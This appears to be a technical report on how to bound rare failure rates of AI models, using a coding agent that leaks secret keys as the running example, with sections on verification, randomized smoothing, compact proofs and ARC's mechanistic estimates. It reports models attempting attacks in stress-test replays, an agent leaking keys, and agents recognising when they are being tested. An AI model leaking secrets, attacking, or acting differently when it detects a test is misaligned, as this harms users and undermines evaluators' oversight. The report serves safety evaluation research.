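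The company can at least measure how easily the agent recognises its tests. It could mix rebuilt sessions with untouched ones, ask the agent to sort them, and report the AUROC alongside the leak results, as Li and colleagues recommend for safety evaluations in general. A score near 0.5, which is no better than chance, would be reassuring if the agent answers honestly, but Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested this assumption.

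### Staged release

A staged release tests the agent on a sample of deployment sessions. The company could give the new agent a random 1% of sessions, about 270 a day, and increase the share if no keys leak. If one session in ten contains the trigger, the agent has a 95% chance of encountering it within the first 29 sessions, which would take about two and a half hours. Testing on sessions drawn at random from the old logs would require 3 million sessions for the same chance.

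The drawback of deploying in stages is that any leak happens in real use. After n sessions without a leak, the leak rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a next stage of 10n sessions could produce 30 leaks if nobody noticed the first. The method depends on monitoring that catches leaks quickly, and it is unsuitable for events so harmful that even one is unacceptable.

Releasing a system only to invited users limits the harm it can do. But invited users are not a random sample, so a clean record with them does not bound the system's behaviour for everyone else. The coding company would have the same problem if it began with volunteers from one engineering team. Even a pilot with randomly chosen users in September would miss a file type that first appears in October.

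### Stress tests

People whose job is to find failures can look for triggers that random sampling would almost never find, by reading the agent's instructions, studying past incidents and trying whatever has recently changed. In the October replays, for example, AISI's researchers started from one incident, built a varied set of scenarios and found that six of the eight models would sometimes attempt the same kind of attack. Automated searches can work too. In February 2026 AISI announced one that produces attacks effective against even the best-defended systems.

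The rates from such tests apply only to the scenarios the testers built. Those scenarios invite an attack, so Mythos 5's 60% is not an estimate of how often it attacks anyone in ordinary use. A search may find nothing because the searchers lacked skill, time or access. The company could measure their skill by planting faults in copies of the agent and counting how many they find, though success with planted faults may not carry over to natural ones.

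A stress test can help bound the leak rate by turning an unknown trigger into a known one, which the company can then sample separately. Suppose testers find the problem with the new file type and engineers fix it. The company can then run 30,000 fresh sessions with the new files and 30,000 without them. If all are clean, and the company allows each bound half of the 5% chance of error, the leak rate in each group is at most 1.2 in 10,000. The overall rate is then also within that bound, whatever share of sessions uses the new files, as long as the mix of sessions within each group does not change.

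## Proving properties of the network from its weights

A proof that covers the inputs containing a trigger cannot miss it, even if the trigger appears in only one session in 100 million and sampling could easily miss it. To find such a proof, a *verifier* (a program that checks properties of networks) uses the weights to calculate what the network does to a whole set of inputs at once.

### Calculating with ranges

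Most networks alternate between linear and nonlinear steps. A linear step multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A nonlinear step then changes each sum separately, often with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each application of ReLU is called a *unit*.

The simplest way to cover a set of inputs is *interval propagation*, which replaces every number in the calculation with a range. Take a network with one input, two units and the output

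y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. There are infinitely many such inputs, but the calculation has only three steps.

1. x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
2. −x also lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This range is sound but too wide to prove the specification. The true range is 0 to 1, because y is the absolute value of x. The intervals allow both units to reach 1 together, although one reaches 1 only when x = 1 and the other only when x = −1.

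Splitting the inputs at zero gives the true range. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is exactly 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. By symmetry, the other half has the same range. The two halves cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

Interval propagation takes little computation, but the ranges it computes widen with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced tighter bounds with intervals in parts of some small image classifiers. This made almost no difference with two layers, but it shifted an output bound by 5.6 with four layers and by 792 with six.

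### Straight lines instead of ranges

A *linear relaxation* keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. It encloses ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's input lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 1, the exact answer, without any splitting.

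The lower bound depends on the slopes. With a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, the sum gives y ≥ x, which guarantees only y ≥ −1. With equal slopes it gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. CROWN, a widely used method, works backwards from the output to express each bound in terms of the original input. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

Relaxations of larger networks usually give loose bounds. At x = 0, the upper line for ReLU(x) is at 0.5, while the true value is 0, and such errors build up over many layers. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier reports an inconclusive result. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that these methods can make "stupid mistakes" because of severe over-approximation, but that they work well in practice.

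### Branch and bound, and solvers

When the bounds are inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem into cases, as in the example. This procedure is called *branch and bound*. A unit is *undecided* if its input could be either positive or negative. The verifier picks an undecided unit, treats the two signs as separate cases and calculates new bounds for each. Within each case, that unit is linear, so it adds no error. The verifier continues until it has proved the property in every case or found a counterexample.

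Each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Twenty undecided units can produce about a million cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10^90. The verifier usually has to check far fewer, because fixing one unit often decides others and the verifier drops a case as soon as the bounds for that case satisfy the specification. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds for thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

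Another approach hands the problem to a general-purpose solver. For each undecided unit with input x and output z, the verifier adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u × a, z ≤ x − l × (1 − a)

Setting a to 1 forces z to equal x, and setting it to 0 forces z to be 0, so the constraints reproduce ReLU exactly. The verifier adds a constraint that the output breaks the specification, so any solution the solver finds is a counterexample. The number of cases still doubles with each a, since each has two possible values, but solvers can skip some of them. NeuralSAT, for example, records combinations of unit signs it has found to be impossible and skips all later cases that contain them.

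### How hard the problem is

In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount. More exactly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Running the network is a quick way to check a proposed counterexample. But a method that could always find one or rule one out quickly could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

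The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is a condition such as "a or not b or c". One way to build the network is to represent true as 1 and false as 0, and give this clause the unit ReLU(b − a − c), which outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The second output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, and it is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. Inputs that make the first output 1 and the second 0 therefore solve the puzzle.

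The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition uses networks like these to test verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 100 such networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Half are built from solvable puzzles and half from unsolvable ones, so the organisers know the right answers in advance.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so the networks people train may be easier to verify. It also doesn't rule out a fast method for all cases, because the P versus NP problem was still unsolved in early December 2026.

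Theorists who argued that the worst case must take exponential time relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A theorem that verification takes exponential time if the hypothesis holds is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to expect verification to take that long.

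The refutation does not make large networks practical to verify. Verification time could still grow faster than any polynomial, and translating a network's arithmetic into 3-SAT requires a great many variables. The NP-completeness result still holds because its proof does not use the hypothesis. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier with only black-box access must, in the worst case, try every input in the set, and the refutation does not change this either.

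### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the matter

Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People sometimes cite it to argue that nobody can verify an AI system, but its proof depends on programs that may run forever.

A network with a fixed context length accepts a finite number of inputs and always stops, because it performs the same number of steps on each. An algorithm could in principle run all 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens and check every result, so the theorem does not apply. In practice, this would take too much computation.

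Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for *every* program. Engineers have proved properties of many particular programs. A later section describes how they could do the same for the software around a model.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 3,618 problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit.

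| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Time limit per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | Same class for a region around a sentence and its paraphrases | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable turn advice for a range of flight situations | About 2 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same label if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds |
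| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label under small pixel changes | 100 seconds |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Distance to an obstacle in the image matches the request | 17 minutes on average |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 | Same label under changes to one or more pixels | 20 minutes on average |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers developed in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems settled.

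Dolcetti and colleagues put the competition's networks at a few million parameters at most, but several networks in the 2026 competition were larger. The largest still had less than a thousandth as many parameters as a language model with hundreds of billions. A network's parameter count also may not reflect how hard it is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, so the verifier can split the input ranges directly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer. On a single graphics processor, the calculation needed over six times as much memory as the weights.

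A more accurate network can be harder to verify. For one benchmark, Kaulen trained image classifiers to be provably robust, then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. One network classified 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust on 66.0% of the images, with 6.6% of the attempts timing out. A wider network classified 85.4% correctly, but α,β-CROWN proved it robust on only 60.3%, and 14.3% of the attempts timed out.

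Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. The verifier is therefore part of a proof's *trusted base*, which is everything we must assume is correct to accept the proof. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs, which a separate program could then check.

Computer arithmetic is also part of the trusted base. Many verification methods assume exact numbers, but the hardware rounds its results. In the competition, some counterexamples broke the specification by so little that rounding could account for it. The organisers now accept such cases separately and do not use them to mark another verifier's proof as wrong. The problem is more serious when a company serves its model in a compressed format, because the proof may apply to different weights from the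 ones in use.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called *attention* lets each token's representation draw on those of other tokens. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) explains that attention is harder to verify than ordinary layers because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, whereas a linear step multiplies its input by fixed weights.

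Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Two flat upper bounds on their product are

xy ≤ x − y + 1 and xy ≤ y − x + 1

At x = 1 and y = −1, the product is −1. The first bound gives 3 and the second gives −1, which is exact. At x = −1 and y = 1, the first bound is exact and the second gives 3. The 2020 method used the same one of the two bounds for every product. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) blend the two and search for the best blend for each product.

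They tested this on ten models, with up to six layers, that classify reviews as positive or negative. The property was that the classification stays the same when the numbers representing one word change slightly. With six layers, the largest change they could verify was up to 3.6 times as large as with the 2020 method. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also blend the two bounds, and report verifying 85% of the cases that existing methods could not. They add that methods guaranteed to settle every case do not yet scale to BERT, a transformer from 2018.

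Attention also contains *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so a change in one score changes all the weights. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that if the verifier has only a separate range for each score, the worst case always has every score at one end of its range. For 49 scores this leaves 2^49 combinations, but they show that sorting the scores by their effect on the output reduces these to 50.

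On a small model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of correctly classified images with a proof from 46.5% to 92.5%. On a model that classifies all ten digits and divides each image into 16 patches, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2% for pixel changes of the same size. In selected small tests, the method took less than a tenth of a second per attempt, compared with about five minutes for branch and bound.

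All these models are classifiers, which produce one label in one pass. For a coding agent, a verifier would have to carry its bounds through thousands of passes. Understanding how a network works might shorten the proofs, as the next section discusses. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), for instance, uses solvers to check explanations of a network's internal circuits.

### Certificates from random noise

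*Randomized smoothing* does not analyse the weights, so it works on much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It applies to a *smoothed* classifier, which runs the original network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common class.

1. The evaluator draws noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and counts how often the network returns the most common class.
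2. The Clopper-Pearson method converts the count into a lower bound p on the probability of that class.
3. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input within a distance R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of the bell curve below it.

The certificate works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so the probability of each class can differ only slightly between the two inputs. If the network assigns all 30,000 noisy copies to the same class, p is at least 0.9999 at 95% confidence and R is about 3.7σ. With 30 million copies, R would increase only to about 5.2σ. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the network less accurate.

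This certificate covers every input within the distance R, including those an attacker would choose, but there is a 5% chance that sampling error made p too high. It also holds only for the smoothed classifier, so the company would have to run the network many times for each decision.

Text needs a different kind of noise, such as deleting tokens at random. Suppose a filter that labels prompts as safe or dangerous receives each token with a probability of 10%. If an attacker replaces six tokens, there is a 53% chance (0.9^6) that the filter receives none of the replacements. The replacements can therefore change the probability of a label by at most 47 percentage points. If the filter labels the original prompt dangerous 99% of the time, it still does so at least 52% of the time after *any* six replacements, so the majority decision stands. The guarantee fails at seven replacements. A filter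 might work tolerably with 90% of the tokens deleted, but a coding agent could not.

### Why these properties do not express "never leaks a key"

Even if a verifier could handle the coding agent at full size, the company would still have to write the specification, and most existing ones would not help. They mainly express *local robustness*, meaning the output stays the same for all inputs close to a given one. A robustness proof around a session in which the agent leaks a key shows that it also leaks in every nearby session, while a proof around a clean session rules out leaks only in sessions close to it. The new type of configuration file that caused the October leaks resembled almost nothing in the old logs, so proofs around the logged sessions would not have covered it.

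The aircraft benchmark has a more useful specification. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, so engineers can state a whole region of dangerous situations as ranges of input values, and the required advice as a comparison between outputs. Nobody has a similar description of all the sessions in which a key might leak. More generally, Dolcetti and colleagues point out that the properties of generative models are harder to identify and formalise than those of classifiers.

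The sentence classifier in the competition comes closest to the company's problem. A language model converts a sentence, such as a request for medical advice, into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generate variations of the sentence, convert those too, and draw the smallest box that contains all the results. The verifier tries to prove that a small second network gives every point in the box the same class. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, so a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

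The company could formalise a narrow part of its claim. If a key is 20 tokens long, a specification could require that the probability of the last token is below 1 in a billion whenever the text so far ends with the first 19. This would make the agent very unlikely to write out the whole key. But it would also prevent the agent from copying the key into a private configuration file, which may be part of its job, and the agent could still leak the first 19 tokens or a re-encoded version. Whether the agent has leaked a key depends on where the text goes, and the network's weights contain no information about which addresses belong to the company.

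Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues concluded in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that existing methods could not deliver provable guarantees for such systems, and recommended statistical ones. For the coding agent, that would mean returning to the sampling problem and its 30 million clean sessions. The company could instead prove properties of the software that controls where the agent's text can go, as a later section explains.

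### Limits that follow from the architecture

Some limits hold for any weights, so proving them requires no analysis of the network. Each pass through the network selects one of about 100,000 tokens, which carries at most 17 bits of information. Fifteen tokens therefore carry at most 255 bits, and an agent that sends only 15 cannot reveal all of an arbitrary 256-bit key, however it encodes the key, to a recipient with no other source of information. This limit does not rule out leaking a key in a real session, which contains thousands of tokens.

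A transformer's fixed number of layers also limits what it can compute, because it performs the same number of steps in sequence however long the problem is. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that circuits of a fixed depth can reproduce anything a transformer with limited numerical precision computes in one pass. Most theorists believe that such circuits cannot track the order of five objects through an arbitrarily long series of rearrangements. If they are right, any given transformer must fail at this task in one pass once the series is long enough. But nobody has proved this belief, and the result does not give the length at which a particular model fails.

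The computational limits no longer apply when the model can write down intermediate results. A model that writes out the order of the five objects after each rearrangement only has to work out one rearrangement per step, and it makes more passes as its text gets longer. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a proof by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues that softmax transformers are Turing-complete, which means that they can carry out any computation a computer can if they have unlimited room to write.

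Tools let an agent get around these limits more directly. Suppose the company proved that its agent's network cannot re-encode a key in a single pass. The agent could still use its command line to run a standard program that re-encodes the file containing the key, without the key passing through the network.

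## Using an understanding of the network to derive bounds and estimates

Verifiers use a network's weights without knowing what the weights do. Someone who has worked out how a network solves its task can skip many of the cases that a verifier would have to check. The field of *mechanistic interpretability* aims to work this out by reverse-engineering networks into algorithms people can follow. Some researchers use this knowledge to write shorter proofs, while others have given up on proof and use it to calculate estimates.

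### Proofs that start from an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a method with two parts. The first is a program C that takes a network's weights and calculates a number. The second is a mathematical argument that for *every* network M of the same design,

C(M) ≤ average score of M over the input distribution

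Running C on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on the network's average score. The score can be anything with an exact definition, and the paper's experiments use accuracy. A lower bound on accuracy also gives an upper bound on the error rate. Neither bound has a confidence level, because C does not sample.

The explanation determines which shortcuts the program takes. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the result as a verifier V(θ, E), which takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a worst-case bound. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program assumes whatever would reduce accuracy most, so a bad explanation weakens the bound but can't make it false.

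Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C. Useful proofs fall between the shortest, which computes nothing and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%, and the longest, which runs the network on every input and gives the exact accuracy.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The team trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, they answered 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences correctly. Four numbers was the longest sequence for which the team could check every case.

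All 151 networks solve the task in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to into the output. In a sequence of one 50 and three 40s, the 50 gets nearly all the attention, but it gets only about 53% if the other three numbers are 49s.

The first shortcut works because attention produces a weighted average. The program only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all such sequences built from the numbers in a four-number sequence, it is also right on that sequence. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every sequence.

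To shorten the proof further, the program treats all numbers well below the largest as one group and uses the worst case for that group. It also finds the minimum contribution of each part of the network separately and adds these minimums together. Like interval propagation, this allows for combinations that can never occur. To reduce this problem, the team moves the predictable part of one contribution into another before taking minimums, which doubled the guaranteed accuracy of one proof.

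| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Highest possible error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Small numbers grouped, with the remedy | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Small numbers grouped, without the remedy | 2 million | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| Simplified attention and direct path, crude error limits | 2 to 4 million | 0.0003% | Almost 100% |

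Gross and colleagues judge a bound by its ratio to the true accuracy, and by that measure the second proof is excellent. But its upper bound on the error rate is 4.7%, almost 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. This matters for rare events. Even if the coding company had a proof that was tight to within a hundredth of a percentage point, the bound on its agent's leak rate could still be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the limit.

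### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation does not cover. In these transformers, the table of attention scores depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. That pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next one, so a table containing only that pattern is very accurate. But the full table is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out takes many operations. When the team instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

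Suppose a calculation has 10,000 leftover errors of size 0.001, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Their total is typically about 0.1 if they are independent, but 10 if they all have the same sign. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless someone shows that the errors partly cancel, which may take as much work as adding them all up. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate.

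Follow-up work has confirmed that better explanations give better bounds. Chughtai and others in 2023 and Stander and others in 2024 gave contradictory explanations of networks trained on *group operations*, a generalisation of arithmetic that includes combining rotations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers had no agreed way to choose between them. Compact proofs provide one, since the better explanation should give a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of group operations gave such a bound.

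The same paper tries to remove the need to write a new proof by hand for every network. It uses a *crosscoder*, a second network that describes the activations in all layers of the first as combinations of shared features. The proof then follows the error of this description from layer to layer:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error in layer l

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If each of ten layers could triple an error, a small error after the first layer could be almost 20,000 times larger after the last.

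The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. This appears to be the largest model for which anyone has obtained partial bounds by this route. The bounds are informative within single MLP layers, the blocks of linear and nonlinear steps between attention layers, but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from several features acting on the same unit at once. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, but made the description about 20% less accurate. This reduces one source of error, but the method is still far from bounding what the model writes.

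*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with pretrained transformers by proving narrower claims. It proves that an observation about one input, such as which earlier word an attention head tracks, holds for every input in a bounded neighbourhood. This can correct mistaken explanations. In one example, a common measure of importance selected the wrong one of two attention heads to remove. Like other local proofs, these do not cover inputs unlike the ones examined.

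### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that calculating the typical case, instead of assuming the worst one, may overcome the problem of accumulating errors. This is the main aim of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety and funded their project. It wants to produce *mechanistic estimates*, which are estimates of a network's behaviour deduced from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

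The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

Observing such an event directly would take about 10^18 samples. Measuring the three conditions separately takes at least 3 million or so, enough to see each one about once. With 100 million samples per condition, each probability would be accurate to about 10%, and the total would still be negligible compared with 10^18.

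The estimate relies on the conditions being independent. Suppose that whenever the first condition holds, the second and third each hold 1% of the time. The true probability is then 10^−10, which is 100 million times the estimate. The coding agent's leaks could easily behave like this. A leak might require the agent to read a key, copy it into a message and send the message outside. In ordinary sessions these actions may be nearly unrelated, but with the new configuration files the agent does all three every time. Butler and Finelli's objection that testing cannot confirm independence applies here too. The group answers that analysing the network should establish the independence and also find the exceptions.

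Proofs and mechanistic estimates therefore fail in different ways. When an explanation leaves out a trigger, the program in a compact proof assumes the worst about the unexplained part, so the bound is too weak to be useful. A mechanistic estimate based on the same explanation can be far too low, with no warning, which can be dangerous. But an estimate does not have to assume that 10,000 small errors are all in the same direction, so it has some chance of working on a large network.

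Researchers at the Alignment Research Center expect the structure of most networks to be too complex for anyone to understand fully, so they don't require the explanation to make sense to people. They want an explanation that is written in a formal language and may be as long as the list of weights, and an algorithm that calculates the estimate from it.

### The matching sampling principle

The group chose random sampling as its standard for judging whether an explanation is complete enough. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has an explanation not much longer than its list of weights, and that an algorithm given this explanation can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computation.

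In symbols, M_θ(c, x) is the output of a network with weights θ, x is the random part of the input and c is a context, such as the question being asked. The explanation is π, and G is the estimating algorithm. An evaluator who averages 1/ε² random samples gets an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The principle requires G to run in time proportional to that of 1/ε² runs of the network, and to satisfy

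E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random inputs. The contexts are needed because, without them, π could contain the answer and G could copy it out.

The algorithm must also be mechanistic, a term the group has not formally defined. The group's main example is a network that takes n-bit inputs and outputs 0 or 1. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs the algorithm tries. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method may count only the inputs it has checked, so it would answer 100/2^n. If the network does output 1 on every input, the weights should contain a reason, and the algorithm may answer 1 only when the explanation includes that reason. By this standard, 30,000 clean sessions would be evidence only about those sessions.

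The group gives another example to show why matching sampling might be possible. A circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple argument gives an estimate of 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. One possible cause is that only the first 10 bits matter, and by chance the circuit outputs 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 settings. The explanation then only has to list the bits that matter, and the algorithm can try all 1,024 settings.

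An algorithm that only matched sampling would not help the coding company, which would still need about as much computation as 30 million sessions. The group hopes that an algorithm that never does worse than sampling would do much better on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure. This is a second conjecture, and the safety case for the research depends on it. The guarantee would also hold only on average over contexts, so it would not by itself give an upper bound for a particular network and event.

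Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call the general conjecture bold. It would imply, for instance, that reasoning about the rules of chess and two programs' strategies is enough to estimate how often one program beats the other, without playing any games.

### Cumulant propagation

The group's most developed method tracks the statistics of the activations through the network instead of individual inputs. These statistics are *cumulants*, which are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first cumulant of a unit's activation is its mean. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which describe how far activations spread and how pairs of them move together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, in single units and in groups of two or three. Cumulants of third order and above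 are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

Wu and colleagues present an algorithm for networks that alternate linear steps with ReLU, have random weights and receive inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

1. Choose a maximum order K. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and is independent of the others, so all other cumulants start at zero.
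2. At a linear step, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights. This is exact. The new means, for example, are the weights multiplied by the old means.
3. At a ReLU step, approximate ReLU by a short sum of polynomials chosen to fit well where the unit's activations usually lie. Use this sum to calculate the cumulants after ReLU from those before it, up to order K.
4. Repeat for every layer. The first cumulant of the output is the estimate of its mean.

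The network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows why the higher orders matter. Let x come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each unit then has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, and their covariance is −0.16. These give the correct mean for the output, 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, and the correct variance, 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.36.

Now suppose the event is that y exceeds 3. A bell curve with this mean and variance gives a probability of 1 in 7,700. The true probability is 1 in 370, because y is the absolute value of x and its distribution has a long upper tail. A standard correction using the third cumulant raises the estimate to 1 in 860, which is too low by a factor of 2.3 instead of about 20.

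Wide networks are easier to analyse because each unit adds up hundreds of inputs, and the distribution of such a sum is usually close to a bell curve. The covariance between two different units also shrinks as the network gets wider, so the algorithm can drop the smaller terms. A unit's variance does not shrink, so the algorithm has to calculate more carefully any quantity in which the same unit appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this more careful calculation and a related adjustment, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

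They also proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and for a small enough target error, the method reaches the same average squared error as sampling with about n times less computation, where n is the network's width. Ignoring constant factors, the method would need 256 times less computation for a network 256 units wide. The proof concerns an average over random weights, so an individual network could be an exception.

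### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks 256 units wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true means. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was 10 to 100 times. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. The method compares less well on running time, because a small share of its operations takes up most of the time. They think better code would fix this.

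To study rare events, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. The estimate used third-order cumulants and about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, a level at which the paper notes that sampling is essentially useless. The method outperformed all the alternatives tested until the probability was nearly as low as 1 in 57 million.

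The coding company's limit of 1 in 10 million falls within that range. But these networks had random weights and did nothing useful. On the small trained language models that Wu and Hilton tested, the methods that extrapolated from activations did worse than importance sampling.

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, a developer could also train a network to reduce them. Training on a good estimate of a catastrophe's probability might teach a model to avoid the catastrophe even if it never appears in the training samples, which ordinary training cannot do. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues used such estimates to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

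### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest to improve these methods. Contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, and could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers acknowledged that their own methods break down as networks get deeper, but they still expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

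The first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant's survey of the published entries, cites a measurement in which the gain from the organisers' third-order method fell from 46 times at 4 layers to 1.3 times at 32, where the method was also unstable. One reason is that an error in the estimated means stays about the same size from layer to layer, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate.

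*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that its team spent most of its effort on analytic methods and that this was the wrong choice. The team had misread a table in the starter kit and believed these methods were winning. Its final entry used an improved form of sampling that was 2.2 times better than the contest's plain sampling with the same amount of computation.

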